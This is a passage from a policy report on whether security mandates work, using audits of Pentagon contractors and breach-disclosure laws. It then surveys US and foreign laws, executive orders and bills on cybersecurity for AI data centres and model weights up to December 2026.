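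A more thorough assessment may not prevent a breach either. Assessors certified the US retailer Target in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it. Defenders of the standard often reply that a breached firm must have stopped complying after its audit. If so, the certificate is less useful to customers, who need to know whether the firm is safe today.

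### Defence contractors who graded themselves

The clearest failure to verify compliance was at the Pentagon. A clause in its contracting rules (DFARS) requires contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 NIST security requirements. Contractors had to attest when bidding that they complied or would comply, and for years the department largely accepted these attestations without checking them.

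In 2019 the department's internal watchdog examined the results. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) began with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out, for example because their contracts had expired or they kept no such information on their own networks. The auditors found deficiencies at all nine that remained. They also went back to one contractor from an earlier audit, which made ten in all:

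- Seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, which asks for something like a token or code as well as a password.
- Seven did not enforce strong passwords.
- Six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities.
- Six did not properly protect sensitive information on removable drives.

One contractor's administrator said multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. An official at another contractor thought it was unnecessary because the building was well guarded. In a separate lapse, classified information spilled onto a commercial cloud and a webmail server and stayed there unprotected for almost two years.

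The auditors did not choose the contractors at random, so their percentages do not apply to all 12,075. They also tested compliance rather than counting successful attacks. But the missing controls were basic ones that hinder ordinary criminals, not advanced defences against spies. The department was also at fault, because its contracting offices had no process for checking firms' security before awarding contracts and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

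The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) describes similar problems across five audits of 29 contractors, published between 2018 and 2023. In four of the five, auditors found contractors that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords. In all five, officials had no process for verifying compliance. Some recommendations had been open for as long as four years.

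A 2020 rule required officials to verify compliance, but only for contracts that the US Department of Defense (DoD) awarded or extended after 30 November that year, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*. An AI mandate that similarly exempted earlier projects could miss data centres that operators are building now and will use for many years.

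Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance may owe three times the government's losses, plus up to $27,018 for each false claim. Private citizens, including employees, can sue on the government's behalf. These penalties should deter deliberate fraud, but they do little about a firm that sincerely believes it complies and has never checked properly.

### The Pentagon's halted fix

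The department's CMMC programme was meant to end this reliance on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, Phase 2 would have required many contractors to have an independent assessment, the programme's most important check (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). In July the Pentagon suspended that phase and began a 60-day review, but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*).

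Officials worried about the burden on small and medium-sized firms. The programme was also short of assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who thought it needed thousands of assessors and had around 100. If 30,000 contractors needed a certificate every three years, each of the 100 would have to complete about two assessments a week. Long queues would then have kept some firms from bidding, even if their security was good.

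The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that over half supported the pause. Many of the responses came from firms that would have had to pay for the assessments, so they are not a neutral sample. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, who previously held Davies's job, argues against loosening the standard. By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

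*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 302 contractors that suggests limits on how far self-assessments can be trusted. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, so scores can be negative. The average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89 to 65 per cent.

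The survey took place in May, two months before the pause, so the pause did not cause this loss of confidence. Firms may have begun to look harder at their own scores when they expected an outsider to check them. If so, the prospect of an audit was already leading firms to assess themselves more honestly. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and gains from doubts about self-assessment. Of the contractors surveyed, 90 per cent supported a legal minimum for cybersecurity, though 74 per cent wanted it to be easier to implement.

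Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that Davies defended the pause by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment describes one moment, while attackers and systems keep changing. Davies also complained that CMMC did not mention the operational technology on production lines. A data centre standard with the same gap would leave out power and cooling systems.

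Both criticisms are fair, but neither justifies relying on self-assessment, which also describes security at one moment and is easier to get wrong. Continuous monitoring or mock attacks could test security more directly than a yearly audit. The Pentagon suspended the audits before it had either of these in place across its contractors, although government teams still assess some contractors.

### Disclosure laws and European spending

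Some of the best measurements of what a security mandate achieves come from studies of laws that make firms tell people about data breaches. American states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that already had one with states that did not yet. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

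That is a modest effect, and its cause is uncertain. Firms may have improved their security to avoid embarrassment, or warned customers may have cancelled their cards in time. Many victims never report identity theft, and publicity about the laws may have led more of them to report it, which would hide part of the benefit.

The result is hard to apply to model weights because nobody can cancel a stolen model the way a customer can cancel a stolen card. A developer also has to notice a theft before reporting it. A disclosure law for AI would probably do more to help governments and other developers respond than to limit the damage from the theft.

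The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveys organisations covered by the bloc's network-security directives. Its *NIS Investments 2024* found that security took up 9 per cent of their IT spending in 2023, up from 7.1 per cent a year earlier. Median spending on security doubled, from €0.7 million to €1.4 million.

The newer directive, NIS2, was not due to become national law until October 2024, so some of the increase may have come from firms preparing early. But the survey has no comparison group of similar firms that the directives did not cover. Its sample also changed between years, and fear of ransomware could have raised budgets without any new law. Even if NIS2 did lead firms to spend more, the survey does not measure how many attacks they stopped.

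### How far the lessons apply to AI

Verification should be easier for AI because there are few leading developers. Mitch and colleagues expect that a regulator could deal with them more directly and adapt its oversight to each one. If a mandate covered 20 developers, ten inspectors would be enough to have one for every two developers, a far higher ratio than a health-care regulator could achieve. Suppliers and smaller operators would be harder to cover, and may have some of the weakest security.

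Having few firms also makes enforcement harder. A regulator can suspend one chemical plant among thousands with little effect on the country, but it may hesitate to suspend a developer whose models the armed forces and hospitals use every day. The firm will know this, so smaller penalties that the regulator is willing to impose may work better than the threat of suspension.

Nuclear power has similarly few sites, with fewer than 60 working plants in the US. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at each plant, and at least every three years a mock attack force tests whether the guards can protect it. These mock attacks measure security much more directly than a paperwork audit does, and they are practical because there are so few plants.

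Security rules can go out of date, as the old chemical guidance and the Pentagon's rules for contractors show. NIST published a new edition of its 110 requirements in 2024, but the Pentagon was still holding contractors to the previous edition in September 2026. Technology changes faster in AI than in any of these industries, so ten years without an update would be far worse for a data centre, where operators may replace the chips two or three times in that period. An AI regulator would need a duty to review its guidance often, and staff with the time to do it.

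Mandates can also lapse or be suspended. Congress let the chemical standards lapse, and the Pentagon suspended independent assessments four months before they were due. RAND's four elements do not include durability, but it matters a great deal for AI data centres because shielded buildings and secure chips take years to prepare. A company that expects the rules to change after the next election may sensibly put off the expensive parts, leaving firms that have already paid for them at a disadvantage.

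The precedents are weakest for defence against state attackers. Even in nuclear power, a long-standing federal rule exempts operators from building special defences against attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The government treats that as its own job. A law that made AI developers responsible for keeping out foreign intelligence services would therefore require more of them, in this respect, than the US requires of companies that run reactors.

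States also break into organisations that have passed security audits. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce departments, even though Microsoft's cloud email service had FedRAMP authorisation. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and criticised the company's security culture. Authorisation evidently did not show that the service could withstand a capable state, though the FedRAMP controls may have stopped many other attacks.

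Classified contracting is the closest precedent for protection against spies. The government gives contractors detailed rules for protecting secrets, and can withdraw a firm's clearance or prosecute people who deliberately mishandle secrets. It also vets the staff, which private employers can't do nearly as well. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the precise rules were easier to understand and follow. However, firms choose to take on this work, and the public can't easily judge how often the protection fails.

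A mandate for AI could produce better evidence than most of these regimes did, if official red teams tested every covered site before and after the rules took effect. Twenty sites would be too few for precise statistics, but enough to notice if red teams got into most sites before the rules and only a few afterwards.

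## What United States plans and laws require

As of December 2026, no US law requires every AI data centre to meet a cybersecurity standard. Federal duties apply to particular groups, such as Pentagon contractors, chip exporters, and companies that let people linked to hostile governments handle Americans' personal data. California has a law covering the largest AI developers, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The national AI plan mostly gives tasks to federal agencies.

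### Security terms for federal land

The federal government came closest to a broad security condition for private AI data centres in January 2025. Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order required the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on their land that companies could lease for data centres capable of training the most advanced models. Bidders had to propose security measures, including rules on who and what could enter, and the departments had to consider these when choosing winners.

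The leases would then "require adherence to technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security". These standards would cover the buildings, the equipment and any model weights that a company developed, used or stored there. The Commerce Department, through NIST and the AI Safety Institute (which CAISI later replaced), would choose the standards after consulting the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would also have had to report their investors and limit the involvement of any investor the departments considered a security risk.

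The order referred to "available" standards, but none existed for AI data centres. The first leases would probably have relied on general controls, such as those in SP 800-53, while the institute wrote guidelines for frontier training. The order set no fines, so each department's remedies would have depended on its leases. Those leases would have needed smaller penalties too, because evicting the owner of a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars is a drastic response to a failed audit. The order would have placed no requirements on companies that built on private land.

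President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before its 1 January 2026 target for starting construction, so nobody found out how well this approach would work. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), speeds up permits and offers loans, grants and tax incentives for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land.

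The new order does not require any cybersecurity standard. Leases on military bases are "subject to security and force protection considerations", which could include cybersecurity but need not. Agencies can still negotiate security terms for each site. The order offers land and faster permits without requiring the stronger security that supporters of conditions would ask for in return.

### The AI Action Plan

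The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day. The plan, copied in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists largely of "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies. One is to "create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The plan assigns this to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, working with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centres.

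This recommendation comes under a heading about military and intelligence data centres. The plan aims for those sites to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. It sets a very ambitious goal for a small number of government sites but does not direct anyone to apply the resulting standard to commercial ones. NIST's draft SP 800-239 has a wider audience but is voluntary for private companies.

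The plan treats commercial sites mainly as partners. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies are to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" to help them protect their work from hackers and insiders. The Defense Department is also to seek agreements with cloud providers and other operators for priority access to computing in a national emergency. These agreements would give it a good reason to ask whether the sites could keep running during an attack, but the plan does not mention security terms for the agreements.

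The plan's language is strongest on foreign equipment. It calls for guardrails "to prohibit adversaries from inserting sensitive inputs to this infrastructure", and for energy and telecommunications systems that support AI to be free of technology from foreign adversaries. But it does not name an agency to write the ban, which would bind operators only if Congress or a regulator turned it into law. The recommendation for high-security standards also has no deadline, so companies and Congress cannot easily tell when the agencies are late.

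### What the 2026 defence act requires of AI contractors

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and members often use it to enact policies that might not pass alone. Section 1513 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains the federal government's most direct security requirement for AI companies.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The Secretary must then change the Pentagon's contracting rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. This duty will apply to any company that has an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such AI.

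The framework has to cover insider threats, supply chains, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its requirements must be stricter where theft or tampering could do more damage to national security. The strictest requirements should give the most capable systems protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government computers used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. This goal is far more demanding than the 110 requirements the Pentagon already imposes on contractors with sensitive information.

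The definition of covered technology is also broad, including the weights, source code and training data of a model that the Pentagon acquires, and the methods used to develop it. Section 1513 could therefore apply to the systems where a developer builds its models. RAND found that federal cloud approval did not fully cover those systems. If a developer sold the same model to the Pentagon and the public, a duty to protect the weights might in practice extend to every commercial site that held a copy.

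The definition does not cover an operator that rents servers to the developer but has no agreement with the Pentagon. Pentagon contracts often require contractors to pass security duties down to their suppliers, and the new rules could do the same. If they don't, the developer will have to negotiate security protections with the operator.

Section 1513 sets no penalty of its own. Once the requirements are in contracts, a company that breaks them could lose business or face damages under the False Claims Act. More seriously, Congress set no deadline for the framework or the new contracting rules. It required only a progress report by 16 June 2026. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a contract rule putting the framework into effect, so section 1513 still bound only the Secretary of Defense.

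The final requirements may also be weaker than the goal suggests, because the Secretary has to weigh the benefits of security against any slowdown in AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this requirement with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They expect the Pentagon to favour speed unless Congress continues its oversight. A presidential memorandum in June added to the pressure for speed by giving officials 120 days to revise their buying processes so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

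Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that the framework is meant to be incorporated into the Pentagon's existing certification programme for contractors. Companies would then not have to learn a separate system. But the next phase of independent assessments remains suspended, so the Pentagon might issue AI requirements before it has a reliable way to check compliance.

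### Guidance against theft by states

Section 6601 of the 2026 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), also requires the director of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries". The agency must identify the vulnerabilities particular to AI and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would most help an adversary who gained access to them.

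Companies may help write the guidance but do not have to follow it. The agency can publish it in classified or unclassified form and decide who should receive it. In a classified version, the agency could describe the methods of particular foreign services, but a data centre operator without cleared staff couldn't read it. As with section 1513, Congress set no deadline.

A House bill, H.R. 3919, would have the same agency write an "AI Security Playbook". According to a summary by the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the playbook would cover systems whose theft would gravely threaten national security, such as those that match human experts in biological weapons, hacking or AI research. This would make it clearer which systems the guidance is for, but following it would still be voluntary.

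According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the section gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt a security policy for the department's AI and required a report on threats and defences by 31 August 2026. The policy would affect contractors only if officials wrote it into their contracts.

### The 2027 defence bill

The next defence act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House approved its version by 219 votes to 206 in July, MeriTalk reported. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on. Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

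Section 234 of the agreed bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot programme for software that automatically checks how well AI systems protect their data. The results might help the Pentagon write better requirements later, but the pilot does not oblige private operators to install anything.

Congressional committees had considered more ambitious measures during the year. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year pilot in which the National Security Agency's AI Security Center would share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. The pilot would give companies warnings that security rules alone cannot provide. The committee also wanted the centre to offer researchers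 a test-bed for AI security.

A draft from a House Armed Services Committee subcommittee included a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate's defence bill would have required contractors that used AI to supply an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the AI's components, before winning a contract. It would also have required them to report changes within 48 hours, according to PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary. Such a list helps officials find every contractor affected by a newly discovered flaw, but it does not make the components safer.

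The same Senate bill offered small businesses up to $100,000 each towards a Level 2 certification, from a total budget of $50 million. The maximum grant would cover nearly all of a small firm's expected certification cost, but the budget would fund only 500 grants of that size.

Negotiators can drop or rewrite any of these measures, so the committee drafts are evidence of what members wanted but may differ from what Congress agreed.

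### Conditions on exported chips

Export controls give the government influence over data centres abroad. A company must get a licence from the Commerce Department before sending advanced AI chips to certain countries or users, and the department can attach security terms to it. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, while civil fines can reach twice the value of the sale. The US first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has changed them repeatedly since.

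In October 2024 the Commerce Department began letting foreign data centres apply to become Validated End Users, which have standing permission to receive chips. Applicants must describe their physical and computer security and accept government inspections. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule that tied large chip exports to security requirements and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

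The government has since relied more on individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each company may receive up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The approvals are conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify in its announcement. Officials may have good reasons to keep some details secret, but other buyers cannot prepare for requirements they haven't seen, and outsiders cannot judge whether the requirements would stop a criminal or a foreign intelligence service.

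Under the AI Action Plan, the Commerce Department is to gather proposals for export packages of American chips, models and software, and several agencies are then to help arrange deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The plan does not list these requirements, but the deals may be its best opportunity to influence private data centres, since foreign buyers must accept the terms to get the chips.

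Exporters also need to know who uses the chips after delivery. WilmerHale advises data centre companies to check who their tenants and cloud customers are and what they intend to use the chips for, and to apply the Commerce Department's list of warning signs. These checks help prevent a banned company from renting computing power, but they don't show whether an approved customer's model weights are safe from theft.

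The 2027 defence bill would add three export measures, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match acts, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. That could help officials find smuggled chips, but not unauthorised remote users. The Senate Intelligence Committee proposed that the Director of National Intelligence analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it. This review could improve the licence's security terms, but it might delay every sale by three months.

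These export conditions set no security standard for data centres in the United States. A US company could therefore have to promise the government stronger security for chips it sends to the Gulf than for the same chips at home.

### Foreign investors and personal data

Some federal rules do apply to domestic private data centres. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a foreign investment or impose security conditions on it. WilmerHale warns that even a minority stake may trigger a review, as can a data centre's location near certain military bases or its link to an undersea cable.

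A Justice Department rule goes further and requires specific cybersecurity controls. Since April 2025 it has restricted deals that would give people or companies linked to six countries, including China and Russia, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. It bans some of these deals and allows others, including many contracts with suppliers, employees and investors, only if the US company meets security requirements written by CISA.

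For example, an operator that holds health records on more than 10,000 Americans and hires a Chinese-owned firm to maintain the servers would have to prevent the firm from obtaining usable data, for instance with encryption and strict access controls. The operator would also need ordinary protections such as multifactor login and timely software updates. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the deal, and a deliberate violation can lead to prison.

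This security mandate carries serious penalties, and CISA wrote it without waiting for an AI standard. But an operator can avoid it by choosing another supplier. It also protects people's data, not model weights, so a developer whose site held no such data would have no obligations under it.

### When companies have to report a breach

Pentagon contractors that hold sensitive information must already report a cyber incident within 72 hours. Under a rule that took effect in December 2023, listed companies must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision. The theft of a leading model's weights could easily qualify, but the company itself decides whether it does.

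A 2022 law will create a much wider duty, requiring critical-infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand the information and ask the Justice Department to go to court. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one. CISA's 2024 draft rule would cover most large firms in the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, so it would probably include many data centre operators through the information technology sector.

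A reporting rule would have mattered in the 2023 OpenAI breach, because the company decided on its own that the authorities did not need to know. The 2022 law might have required a report, depending on how CISA defines a substantial incident. A theft that copied valuable files without disrupting any service would be an important test of that definition.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most direct law in force on the security of model weights. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering.

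The law lets each developer decide how strong its protection should be. A company can comply by promising to stop criminals, even if it promises nothing about foreign governments. But if it breaks a published promise, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly, but competitors can still lower their standards together.

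The maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity or a customer's lawsuit might therefore worry a company more than the fine.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and used it in secret, the developer might never have to report the theft to California.

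From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish their safety practices and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, which may give New York more expertise than it would have if it enforced the law only through the courts.

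Both laws regulate developers, so a company that only runs data centres has no direct duty under their main provisions. A developer can pass its promises on to the operator by contract, but the state cannot fine an operator that breaks them.

The federal government has been trying to discourage strict state rules. The AI Action Plan calls for agencies to consider a state's AI laws when they award certain funds, and to limit funding that those laws could make less effective. GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reports that the administration blames the differences between state laws on the absence of a national rule. A single federal rule would be simpler for companies, but if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their security provisions, developers could drop promises that California can now enforce.

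### The expired law on government data centres

The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 told the White House budget office to write minimum requirements for data centre cybersecurity, resilience and availability, and agencies had to implement them. The law covered only federal agencies, not private AI sites, and it expired on 1 October 2026.

GAO's *Federal Data Centers*, published the following month, reviewed 24 large agencies, 21 of which had data centres. GAO compared their documents with five budget office requirements and found that, as of August, no agency had fully addressed all five.

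| Requirement | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make important data centre decisions at agency level | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Monitor operations with automated tools | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Consider energy and water use (agencies with new data centres only) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Keep services available | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Information and physical security | 4 | 17 | 0 |

GAO reviewed documents rather than trying to break in, and an agency could be placed in the middle column for missing one part of the security requirement or most of it. The result therefore does not mean that 17 agencies had left their data centres open to attack. Many agencies reported that they met the availability requirement but could not show that they had a process for deciding how much downtime they could tolerate.

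Still, the White House can direct these agencies, and after nearly three years only four could show full compliance on security. A regulator would have less control over private companies, although it could fine them, which the budget office cannot do to an agency. GAO recommended that Congress renew the law or write a new one that takes account of changes such as the growth of AI. Although the law has expired, agencies must still protect their computers under a separate federal law on information security.

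### The June 2026 order and bills in Congress

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued another AI security order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs CISA to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies about their own computers, but it creates voluntary arrangements for private companies. The Treasury, with the National Security Agency and CISA, is to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate finding and repairing software flaws.

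The same three agencies are to design a framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency will test models and decide which are powerful enough for the framework to cover. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. That access is subject to appropriate requirements on cybersecurity and insider threats, but these protect the model while officials have it and do not oblige the developer to improve its own data centre.

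The order also prohibits using this part to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* interprets this as a continued preference for voluntary cooperation over mandates. But the wording covers only the development and release of models, so it would not stop Congress from regulating data centres or an agency from using a power it already has.

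The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of critical infrastructure that should get help from AI-based defences. It does not add AI or data centres to the list of critical sectors, and neither appeared to have become a separate sector by early December. Many data centre companies already fall within the information technology or communications sectors.

Among the bills before Congress, the proposals from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan come closest to a mandate for AI developers, and they could impose fines far larger than California's. Congress did not appear to have passed either proposal by early December 2026. If either passed, the strength of its protection would depend heavily on what the licensed auditors were willing to accept.

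The table sets out the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who it covers | Security duty | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | | | | |
| California's frontier AI law | Largest developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largest developers | Publish safety practices, report incidents in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
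| Justice Department data rule | US firms in certain deals with people linked to six countries | Meet CISA's requirements or avoid the deal | Fines, prison | April 2025 |
| 2022 incident-reporting law | Critical-infrastructure firms | Report serious incidents in 72 hours | Court action | When CISA's final rule takes effect |
| **Conditional** | | | | |
| Existing Pentagon contract rules | Contractors with sensitive information | Meet 110 NIST requirements | Lost contracts, damages | End of 2017 |
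| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Pentagon AI contractors | Follow a future security framework | Contract remedies | No date set |
| Chip export approvals | Exporters and foreign data centres | Follow the terms of each approval | Fines, prison, lost access to chips | Varies |
| **Voluntary** | | | | |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | AI data centre operators | None | None | Draft, July 2026 |
| National Security Agency guidance | AI developers and researchers | None | None | No date set |
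| June 2026 executive order's framework | Developers of models with advanced hacking abilities | None unless they take part | None | Design due August 2026 |

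## What other countries' plans and laws require

Governments outside the United States have mostly treated AI policy and data centre security as separate subjects. Their AI plans focus on building more computing capacity, while data centre operators' security duties come from general cybersecurity laws that also cover power companies, hospitals and railways. The European Union has gone furthest in combining the two, as its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect the physical infrastructure the models run on.

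### AI plans are mainly about capacity

One of the 50 recommendations in Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is to reduce the security and sustainability risks of AI infrastructure. The plan does not specify a standard or how strong an attacker the infrastructure should resist. It gives more attention to AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get faster grid connections and cheaper power. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government has designated five zones, which can support sites of more than 500 megawatts.

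In October 2026 the government also published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant. Companies get help connecting to the grid sooner if their projects count as "strategic" and pass tests, including on environmental standards and local skills. Supporters of security conditions want this kind of bargain, but the covenant is meant to win over local communities. Grid connections can take years, so ministers could probably get companies to accept independent security audits in return for faster connections, without a new law.

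The EU's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to at least triple the bloc's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also help pay for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Its security measures mostly concern who controls the computers. The plan promised a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would speed up construction and ensure that a few highly critical services could run on secure EU-based cloud systems. The Act was not yet law in December 2026. European control might protect a service from pressure by a foreign government, but it would not by itself prevent theft.

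Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 also seeks data centre investment, and relies mainly on existing laws instead of a general AI act. The country is now working on legislation for data centres, according to Lee's Straits Times article *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026). The article links the new rules in several countries to pressure on electricity, water and land.

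China's plans include more about security. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for very large computing clusters and for computing power that is cheap, green and secure. A 2023 computing infrastructure plan from six government bodies has a section on network, data and supply chain security. Neither document sets out controls that an inspector could check.

Singapore's National AI Strategy of 2023 promises more high-performance computing and a higher baseline of security for AI. The government has since connected its AI policy to a binding law. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a press release from the digital ministry (MDDI), presents the bill as part of the foundation for Singapore's "AI ambitions", although the bill also covers ordinary cloud sites.

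The United Arab Emirates has an AI strategy that runs to 2031, and the Emirati company G42 is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers* (2026), from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory, argues that discussions of AI governance neglect the security of infrastructure. That criticism applies to most of these plans, but several of the same governments regulate data centres through other laws.

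### Which sites the laws cover

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation set no minimum legal requirements for their cybersecurity, as Freshfields' *UK plans major cyber security reforms* points out. Regulations from 2018 cover cloud computing services, so a company that rents out servers may already have duties as a cloud provider. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend those regulations to data centres themselves.

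The bill would set a capacity threshold of 1 megawatt for most data centres and 10 megawatts for enterprise sites, which serve only their owner, according to Freshfields. The government chose these figures to include data centres "whose disruption could have the greatest impact" without burdening small operators (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

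Any site that made full use of a growth zone would be far above both thresholds. AI racks use so much power that even small sites would exceed the lower threshold. Foxconn's one-gigawatt design has 3,557 racks, or about 280 kilowatts for each rack and its share of the cooling, so four or five racks would probably be enough to exceed it. But a developer could put 33 of these racks, worth about $300 million, in its own building and stay below the 10-megawatt threshold.

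Power capacity is a reasonable measure of how many people an outage would affect, but a poor measure of what a thief could steal. A single modern rack has enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model several times over, so a thief could copy the same weights from a small test site as from the largest campus in the country. A law meant to prevent the theft of weights would therefore need to cover every site that holds a valuable copy, whatever its size.

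Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which Parliament passed on 7 October 2026, also sets a power threshold. It requires a security licence for data centres designed to supply at least 10 megawatts to their computing equipment, and for cloud companies that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. Lee reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet these thresholds. The licence does not cover data centres that an operator uses only for internal purposes, according to MDDI's press release.

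Whether the EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers a data centre depends on the size of the company. It generally covers a data centre company that has at least 50 staff, or whose annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The financial test matters more for AI data centres because they need few staff. Clark and colleagues mention a £10 billion campus planned for Blyth, in northern England, that could hold ten data centres and create 400 permanent on-site jobs, an average of 40 per data centre.

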